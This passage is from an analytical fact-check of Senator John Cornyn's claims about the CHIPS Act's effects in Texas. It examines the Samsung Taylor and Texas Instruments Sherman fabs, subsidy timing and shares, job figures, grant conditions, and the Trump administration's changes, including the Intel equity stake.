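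Customers have reserved all of the first fab's planned capacity, but it has yet to begin full production. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that trial runs would take place in the middle or second half of December, about two years behind the original schedule. Samsung plans full-scale production for early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. Lee (2026) reported on December 4 in *Samsung Electronics says it has sites for 11 semiconductor fabs in US* that the company has also broken ground on the second fab. Samsung aims to begin mass production there in 2030.

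### Texas Instruments and GlobalWafers in Sherman

Texas Instruments, based in Dallas, makes analog chips, which handle power and signals, and small processors for cars, appliances and industrial machines. On November 17, 2021, it announced that it would build up to four fabs in Sherman, north of Dallas, potentially investing about $30 billion and creating 3,000 direct jobs. Rich Templeton, then chief executive, described the project as long-term capacity planning to strengthen the company's competitive position and meet customer demand (Texas Instruments, 2021). The announcement did not mention federal subsidies.

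Templeton broke ground on May 18, 2022, while Congress was still negotiating the funding. The first fab, SM1, began production in December 2025, in line with the company's original forecast. Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* lists SM1 as the only fab in production and now puts the site's potential cost at $40 billion.

Cornyn wrote in his July 2026 op-ed that Texas Instruments had received an award of $1.6 billion, which "allowed the company to construct new wafer fabrication facilities." He gave this as an example of what companies had done "back home." The award covers three fabs, two of them in Texas. The Texas Tribune reports that up to $900 million is for the two in Sherman, and NIST's *CHIPS For America Awards in Utah* shows that up to $700 million is for the third, in Lehi, Utah. Cornyn's figure is correct for the whole award but overstates the Texas portion by more than three-quarters.

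The award also covers only some of the work in Sherman. It supports the cleanroom and equipment at SM1 but only the building's outer shell at SM2, according to Texas Instruments (2024).

GlobalWafers' plant, also in Sherman, makes blank wafers for chipmakers and is not a fab. The Texas Tribune reported that the company could receive up to $380 million for the plant. Cornyn wrote in his op-ed that GlobalWafers and the memory chip company Micron had just announced a joint investment to expand the plant.

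He also wrote that a large share of the federal money had gone to fabs capable of making memory chips, which would help companies meet demand from AI. The two Texas projects are poor examples of this because Taylor's federal award is for processors, and Sherman makes analog chips and small processors with much older technology. Of the two, only Taylor has orders for advanced AI chips.

### Whether the subsidies caused the investment

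The table shows how late the federal money came in each project.

| Step | Samsung, Taylor | Texas Instruments, Sherman |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces the project | November 23, 2021 | November 17, 2021 |
| Construction begins | 2022 | May 18, 2022 |
| CHIPS and Science Act becomes law | August 9, 2022 | August 9, 2022 |
| Preliminary award | April 15, 2024 | August 2024 |
| Final award | December 20, 2024 | December 20, 2024 |
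| First fab begins production | Trial runs due December 2026 | December 2025 |
| Grant payments | Due as Samsung meets milestones | $555 million in early 2026, after production began |

Neither company had a promise of federal money when it announced its project. Texas Instruments also built for more than two years without a grant payment. Its financial figures, compiled in edgar.tools' *TEXAS INSTRUMENTS INC*, show no cash benefit from the law in 2023 and $588 million in 2024, all from the tax credit. The $555 million grant payment in the first quarter of 2026 was tied to the start of production at SM1 (Texas Instruments, 2026). Cornyn's phrase "used this funding to build" is misleading about SM1 because the company paid for much of the work before it received the grant money.

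The subsidies may still have had an effect. The Senate had approved $52 billion for the CHIPS programs in June 2021, five months before both announcements, and Kim's thanks to Congress suggest that Samsung was paying attention. A company can start building because it expects a subsidy, as TSMC may have done in Arizona. It can also slow down or cancel a project it has announced, so later awards may have helped keep these projects going. The dates cannot show what either company would have done without the law.

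Cornyn has a better case with Samsung's second Taylor fab. Samsung included it in the expanded plan that came with the preliminary award in 2024, and broke ground only after the award was final. The tax credit's end-of-2026 deadline may also have affected the timing. *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung itself cited demand, saying its advanced capacity was not keeping pace with orders.

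Samsung had also considered a much larger expansion before the law passed. In applications for Texas tax incentives, it outlined nine more fabs in Taylor and two in Austin, at a cost of up to $192.1 billion over 20 years. The governor's office welcomed the possible investment on July 20, 2022, a week before the Senate passed the chips bill. Samsung said in the applications that the plans were not final, so they show its interest in expanding but not that it would have done so without federal help.

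Federal subsidies are an even weaker explanation for why the first Samsung fab went to Texas. All four finalists were in the United States, and Samsung could have sought the same federal aid in New York or Arizona. Cornyn's claim is more plausible as an explanation for why Samsung chose the United States over South Korea, since the subsidies may have made an American site more attractive. Local incentives, land, labor and the existing Austin plant are more likely reasons for choosing Taylor.

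### Grants, the tax credit and state money

The grants cover a modest share of the companies' planned spending. The percentages below are upper limits because the government states the maximum for each grant and the minimum for each investment.

| Award | Federal grant | Planned investment | Grant as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, preliminary | $6.4 billion | $40 billion | 16.0% |
| Samsung, final | $4.745 billion | $37 billion | 12.8% |
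| Texas Instruments, three fabs in Texas and Utah | $1.61 billion | $18 billion | 8.9% |

The 25 percent tax credit could be worth much more than the grants. If all spending qualified, the credit would bring total federal support to about 38 percent of Samsung's investment and 34 percent of Texas Instruments', though some spending will not qualify. When Texas Instruments received its final award, it expected $6 billion to $8 billion from the credit across its American factories, about four to five times its grant.

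By that estimate, the credit accounts for roughly four-fifths of the federal support that Texas Instruments expected, so the company would have received most of that support under Cruz's credit-only approach. Cornyn, however, emphasized the grants. His op-ed described the funding as $40 billion in manufacturing incentives and $13 billion for research and workforce training, and did not mention the credit.

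Texas Instruments had already benefited more from the credit than from the $555 million grant payment. It used about $1.2 billion in credits to reduce its taxes from 2024 through June 2026, according to its annual figures and *TI reports second quarter 2026 financial results and shareholder returns* (2026).

State and local governments contributed separately. Texas gave Samsung a $27 million job-creation grant in 2021, less than 0.2 percent of the $17 billion project. Williamson County's package included an agreement tying its incentives to the company's performance.

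Governor Abbott signed the Texas CHIPS Act, a separate state law, in June 2023. Cornyn says the federal legislation spurred it, which is plausible, since the state law came less than a year after Congress funded the CHIPS programs and used a similar mix of company grants and research money. According to *Texas’ microchip industry investment luring high-profile firms* (Cobler, 2026), the $1.5 billion law gave the University of Texas at Austin $440 million for a research center, funded another center at Texas A&M, and put $698.3 million into grants for companies. Lawmakers later added $250 million to the grant fund.

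By July 2026, the fund had paid $512.3 million to 29 projects, about 5.5 percent of their combined investment of $9.3 billion. Texas Instruments received a $33.6 million grant, but for a plant in Richardson, not Sherman (Waco Tribune-Herald's *Texas awards TSIF grant to Texas Instruments fab expansion*, 2026). The law came too late to influence either company's 2021 announcement, although it may have encouraged later expansions.

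### The 42,000 jobs

In the June speech, Cornyn said Texas had more than 42,000 semiconductor jobs "thanks to these investments." Seventeen months earlier, *President Trump must focus on CHIPS act for Texas, U.S. manufacturing success* (Cornyn and McCaul, 2025) had given the same number, "with more to come thanks to our joint efforts."

Samsung and Texas Instruments had received their final awards only five weeks before that op-ed appeared, and neither the Taylor factory nor the Sherman factory was producing chips, so the new fabs could not have created most of those jobs. If the jobs number was accurate in January 2025, it was probably out of date by June 2026, after SM1 had opened.

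Estimating the law's effect requires comparing the current workforce with its size before August 2022, but Cornyn gave no earlier number in the op-ed or the speech. The industry was already large by then. Texas Instruments had fabs in Dallas and Richardson, Samsung had been in Austin since the 1990s, and a trade magazine ranked Texas first in the country for chip capacity in 2021 (Business in Texas' *Samsung selects Taylor, TX, site for $17 billion chip manufacturing facility*).

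The official forecasts suggest a much smaller contribution. NIST expects Samsung's projects to support more than 3,500 manufacturing jobs within five years of the award, and NIST's *Texas Instruments (Texas)* estimates more than 1,500 at Sherman. Together that is about 5,000 jobs, or 12 percent of Cornyn's total, and many do not exist yet. The 5,000 figure leaves out construction workers, suppliers and smaller projects, so the full effect could be larger.

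Cobler cites a higher industry count of more than 47,000 workers at 57 Texas sites in 2026, including materials plants and research centers. The difference from Cornyn's figure may reflect growth or a broader definition of the industry. Cobler attributes the recent expansion to federal investment and data center construction. Steve Putna, who directs Texas A&M's Semiconductor Institute, gave more weight to the incentives, saying they had significantly replenished the state's chip industry. His institute receives money from the Texas CHIPS Act.

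## Cornyn on the program under Biden and Trump

### The childcare requirement

On February 28, 2023, the Commerce Department published the rules for companies seeking grants to build fabs. Any company that asked for more than $150 million had to submit a childcare plan for the workers who would build the plant and the staff who would run it. NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* gives companies several ways to comply, including a center at or near the site, an agreement with existing providers, or subsidies for parents. No federal grant program had required a childcare proposal before, according to The 19th (2023).

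Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the requirement as a way to find workers. "This is a math problem," she told reporters, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Feds to Hand Out $39B to Chip Makers in Workforce Development Subsidies* (2023). Chipmakers needed more people in a tight labor market, and she said a lack of affordable childcare was keeping many women out of it. Her department estimated that the fabs could need more than 100,000 construction workers and 90,000 operating staff. But research cited in the CHIPS Program Office's *Building a Skilled and Diverse Workforce* (2023) suggests only a modest benefit, with a 10 percent cut in childcare costs raising mothers' employment by 0.5 to 2.5 percent.

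Cornyn responded in a Senate speech on March 16, printed in the Congressional Record. He congratulated Raimondo on her team's work and said that Congress and the administration were "by and large" in agreement. He also approved of asking applicants for financial models and construction plans. But he said the childcare requirement was not in the statute and had not been part of Congress's debate. He feared that other conditions would follow and that the program would become a "Trojan horse" for unrelated policies.

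Cornyn was willing to let the department consider a company's childcare plans but not require them. He expected most chipmakers to offer childcare anyway, because they competed for skilled staff. If he was right, his main objection would be the precedent, as with the prevailing wage rules in 2021. Raimondo's case would also be weaker, since a mandate would bring in few extra workers. Cornyn's prediction is more plausible for engineers than for construction workers.

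Cornyn was right that the law's eligibility requirements do not mention childcare, but they do require applicants to commit to "worker and community investment," including programs that expand job opportunities for economically disadvantaged people. The department used this requirement to justify its childcare rule, which was a specific and unusual way to pursue the broad goal Congress had set.

Some of Cornyn's other warnings went beyond the published rules. He worried that a childcare mandate could exclude religious providers, but the rules let companies use existing providers. He also said grants should not depend on a company's relations with labor unions. The department "strongly encouraged" but did not require project labor agreements, contracts with unions that set the terms for a construction job. Companies without one had to file an extra plan for avoiding delays, so Cornyn had some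 basis for saying the rules favored companies that worked with unions.

His most serious concern was that applicants offering free childcare would beat others that did more for national security. There is little sign of this in the awards. The Commerce Department had awarded $33.7 billion by the end of January 2025, according to its inspector general's report *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (2025). About four-fifths of that went to advanced processors, advanced memory chips and a program to supply secure chips to the military and intelligence agencies. The largest grants went to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung, which would have been leading candidates under almost any criteria.

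The extra conditions may instead have slowed the awards. The department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, almost 19 months after it published the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) quotes one applicant as saying in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected." The research service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up reviews, but it does not estimate how much delay the childcare rule caused.

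### The exemption from environmental review

Cornyn also complained in the March 2023 speech about "permitting snafus." Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and a large grant for a fab could require such a study. The Building Chips in America Act, which became law on October 2, 2024, exempted some subsidized projects from this requirement.

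Cornyn did not cosponsor the Building Chips in America Act. LegiScan's *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2023) lists Mark Kelly of Arizona as the lead sponsor and Todd Young, Bill Hagerty, Sherrod Brown, Kyrsten Sinema and Ted Budd as cosponsors. A later count in the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Building Chips in America Act*, matches that list, with three Republican cosponsors, one Democrat and one independent. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, so Cornyn did not block it.

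Other Texans were more prominent in the effort. An industry statement in Semiconductor Digest names McCaul among the House leaders and Ted Cruz as a Senate sponsor alongside Kelly, although LegiScan does not list Cruz as one. The Texas Tribune describes Cruz as a leader on the bill. He could support removing a regulatory obstacle without endorsing the grants.

Permitting disputes continued after the exemption. Micron still needed a federal review for its fab in Clay, New York, because the project would fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. The Congressional Research Service found that companies had delayed projects for other reasons too, including uncertainty about federal money, a shortage of skilled workers and weak customer demand.

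### The January 2025 appeal to Trump

A week after President Trump returned to office, Cornyn and McCaul published an op-ed in the Austin American-Statesman urging him to "reclaim" the program. They called it a "brainchild of his first administration" and said Trump's national security team had been the first to identify chips as a weakness in American supply chains. They asked him to drop some grant conditions and direct money to the most efficient factories, "many of which are in Texas."

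Some evidence supports crediting Trump's first administration. McCaul told The Texas Tribune that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had approached him in 2020 for help in moving chip supply chains out of Taiwan. But Trump himself vetoed the defense act that created the programs, for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him. Cornyn did not mention Trump when he described the program's origins in his March 2023 speech. Crediting Trump in 2025 was also a sensible way to win over a president who had called the program "ridiculous" that month.

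The op-ed exaggerated how far the program had progressed in Texas. Cornyn and McCaul listed X-Fab, IntelliEPI and Sumika among the companies that had seen "immense benefits." All three had only nonbinding preliminary agreements, and the department had signed the ones with IntelliEPI and Sumika 11 days earlier. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed all three as having no final award.

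Cornyn and McCaul also accused Biden of imposing "divisive DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The grant rules did require every applicant to write an "equity strategy" for recruiting economically disadvantaged workers and promoting diversity. The department also wanted companies to seek out suppliers owned by women, minorities and veterans, and it looked for applicants willing to adopt policies on diverse candidate pools. These provisions called for plans and outreach but did not set hiring quotas. Fox News reported on a memo from Representative Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that objected to many of them.

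However, Congress had written some of this into the 2022 law that Cornyn voted for. A provision in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to increase outreach to economically disadvantaged people and to businesses owned by minorities, veterans and women. According to a report by the CHIPS Program Office, this provision is Section 104, and the office applied its goals at each step of the program. The department went beyond the law by adding the childcare plan and a separate climate plan. Cornyn and McCaul had a fair complaint about those additions, but they were wrong to attribute the whole diversity effort to Biden.

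### Trump's call for repeal

On March 4, 2025, Trump told a joint session of Congress that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing." He asked Speaker Mike Johnson to "get rid of" it and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. He said of the companies, "They take our money and they don't spend it," and argued that tariffs would persuade them to build in the United States at no cost to the government.

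That complaint was wrong about how the grants worked. Companies generally had to invest first, as Texas Instruments did in Sherman, and were paid when they completed agreed steps.

Cornyn defended the law without attacking Trump. In The Hill's *GOP lawmakers balk at Trump’s call to repeal CHIPS Act*, he called domestic production of advanced chips "a national security and economic imperative" and warned that losing supplies from Taiwan would cause a depression. He said he understood why Trump might look for an alternative to taxpayer money, and he was open to "tweaks around the edges." But he thought repeal would save little because the money was "essentially spent." McCaul was blunter, telling The Texas Tribune that Trump "went off script and was not well informed."

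A few days later, Cornyn told The Washington Times (2025) that he would be happy to work with the administration on improvements. He gave Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "a lot of credit" for TSMC's $100 billion expansion in Arizona, but said the law's tax credit had laid the foundation. He also said he would rather encourage private investment than give government grants. Of the law's Republican supporters interviewed by the newspaper, only Hagerty was willing to see it repealed. On March 12, the White House repeated its call for full repeal, but a repeal bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

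Cornyn's claim about the money was roughly right if "spent" meant promised. By January 31, 2025, the department had awarded about 86 percent of the $39 billion for manufacturing, and $4.6 billion was still unawarded. Axios reported that the awards were binding contracts. But on the day of Trump's speech, SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) reported that the department had not yet paid the companies most of the funding.

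The table compares awards and payments at several dates. The figures for April 2026 come from *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The March 2025 figures for TSMC come from SiliconANGLE (2025).

| Recipient and date | Grants awarded | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, March 2025 | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 23% |
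| Intel, August 2025, before the government took a stake | $7.9 billion | $2.2 billion | 28% |
| All companies, April 2026 | $31.2 billion | $13.1 billion | 42% |
| All companies except Intel, April 2026 | $23.3 billion | $5.2 billion | 22% |

The Trump administration was able to cancel research awards funded with money that Cornyn had described as essentially spent. By January 2025, the department had awarded almost $8.3 billion of the $11 billion the law set aside for chip research. It later canceled awards worth $7.8 billion, including a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research center. The department said the government had set up Natcast illegally and that the agreement was void. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025.

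### How the Trump administration changed the program

Trump did not get a repeal, but his administration changed the terms of many awards. On March 31, 2025, he placed the CHIPS office under a new Investment Accelerator, which was supposed to negotiate better deals than Biden had. Lutnick told senators in June that a federal contribution of "4% or less" of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more. Neither gave up any of its grant, and Micron received another $275 million.

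Between January 2025 and April 2026, the department amended its agreements with 14 companies. Nine agreed to change their workforce terms, including by removing childcare requirements. Cornyn had wanted this since 2023. The department also dropped profit-sharing terms for two projects and revised them for a third. Under Biden's rules, companies with large grants generally had to return part of any profits that far exceeded their forecasts. Those rules already gave taxpayers a way to get a return, although White House spokesman Kush Desai said Biden had put diversity ahead of one.

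The most disputed change came in August 2025, when the government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. It paid with $8.9 billion that the company was already due to receive, including $5.7 billion from the unpaid part of its factory grant and $3.2 billion for the secure chips program. "We should get an equity stake for our money," Lutnick said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*).

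In return, the department removed the construction and production milestones that Intel had not yet met. It treated all six Intel projects as complete because the company had already spent enough on eligible costs to match its award. Intel's fab in New Albany, Ohio, was still unfinished, and the company had postponed its opening from 2026 to 2030. The government gained a share in Intel's future value but could no longer withhold grant payments if the company failed to finish its fabs. It kept one protection for domestic manufacturing, the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its chipmaking business fell below 51 percent.

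Young, who had helped write the 2022 law, said it was not intended to let the government take an equity stake. He supported the administration's aim of strengthening economic and national security but did not want it to repeat the approach with other companies, according to the Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act*. Senator Mark Warner, who had written the 2020 bill with Cornyn, said in a statement from his office that the stake "may or may not be the right approach."

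Other reactions did not follow party lines. Republican Rand Paul called the stake a step toward socialism, while Bernie Sanders supported it, arguing that taxpayers deserved a return on their grants. Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake* and Chalfant's *Uncommon bonds* (2025) describe a wide range of views in Congress, but neither quotes Cornyn. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the stake.

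The administration went on to make similar deals with smaller companies:

| Company | Purpose | Federal money | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | Mining, metals and magnets | $277 million grant and $1.3 billion loan | $277 million in equity, plus warrants valued at about $302 million |
| Crucible Metals | Metal refining | $210 million grant | Equity |
| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | $50 million grant | Equity |
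| SandboxAQ | AI research on chip materials | $500 million grant | Equity |
| I-Pulse | Chips for harsh environments | $250 million grant | Equity |
| xLight | Light source for chipmaking machines | $150 million grant | Equity |

Warrants give their holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. The department has also offered nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, together worth about $2 billion, and plans to take equity in return for those too. The research fund pays for the quantum awards and the awards to SandboxAQ, I-Pulse and xLight. GAO found that the department had not explained how these awards fit the research programs that Congress required.

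Congress made the largest change to the subsidies in the 2025 tax law, which raised the investment tax credit from 25 to 35 percent. Cornyn voted for the law, which the Senate passed 51 to 50 that July. The increase would be worth $3.7 billion on Samsung's $37 billion Texas investment if all the spending qualified for the higher rate.

The higher credit also weakens the case for new grants. Cornyn's 2022 speeches implied two possible costs for an American fab. The higher was $14.3 billion, or $4.3 billion more than in Taiwan. A 25 percent credit on that fab fell about $700 million short of closing the gap, but a 35 percent credit would be worth $5 billion, enough to more than close it. The change suited Cornyn's stated preference for encouraging private investment over grants, and it brought the credit closer to the 40 percent he had proposed in 2020.

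### Cornyn's July 2026 verdict

In his July 2026 op-ed, Cornyn was much harsher about the Biden administration than he had been in 2023. He wrote that it had "hijacked" the program for a DEI agenda and other unrelated policies, "diluting the resources made available." He said the Trump administration had "refocused the program toward actually reshoring this critical supply chain."

The spending figures do not support the claim about dilution. By January 2025, the department had set aside $293 million for workforce development, less than 1 percent of the money it had awarded, and that sum included ordinary job training. The figure excludes companies' compliance costs, so the conditions may have burdened them without diverting much federal money.

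Most of the reshoring that Cornyn credited to Trump's changes also depends on awards made under Biden. Of the 49 manufacturing projects with awards by July 2026, 40 received theirs under Biden. Those 40 account for about $30.7 billion of the $31.7 billion in grants. The Trump administration's nine new projects received $765 million. Two of them, at Bosch and Powerex, already had preliminary agreements for the same amounts from Biden's last months in office.

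The other seven new projects produce metals, minerals and magnets. In 2023, Cornyn had objected to the idea of companies that did not make chips winning grants by meeting unrelated conditions. These projects do not clearly conflict with that objection, because the law covers materials used in chipmaking and he had also called for less dependence on China for rare earths. But they moved new grants away from fabs, which he still presented as the program's main achievement.

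Cornyn's claim of a new focus is strongest on grant conditions, since the administration removed childcare terms he had opposed. It is weaker on research, where his op-ed praised the laws' funding but did not mention the canceled awards. GAO estimated that changing the plan for the national research center had lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative expenses.

He wrote that permitting delays and state environmental rules were still holding up some projects, and asked Congress to address them. He then drew his contrast with China's "government command economy." The op-ed does not mention the government's stakes in Intel or any other company.
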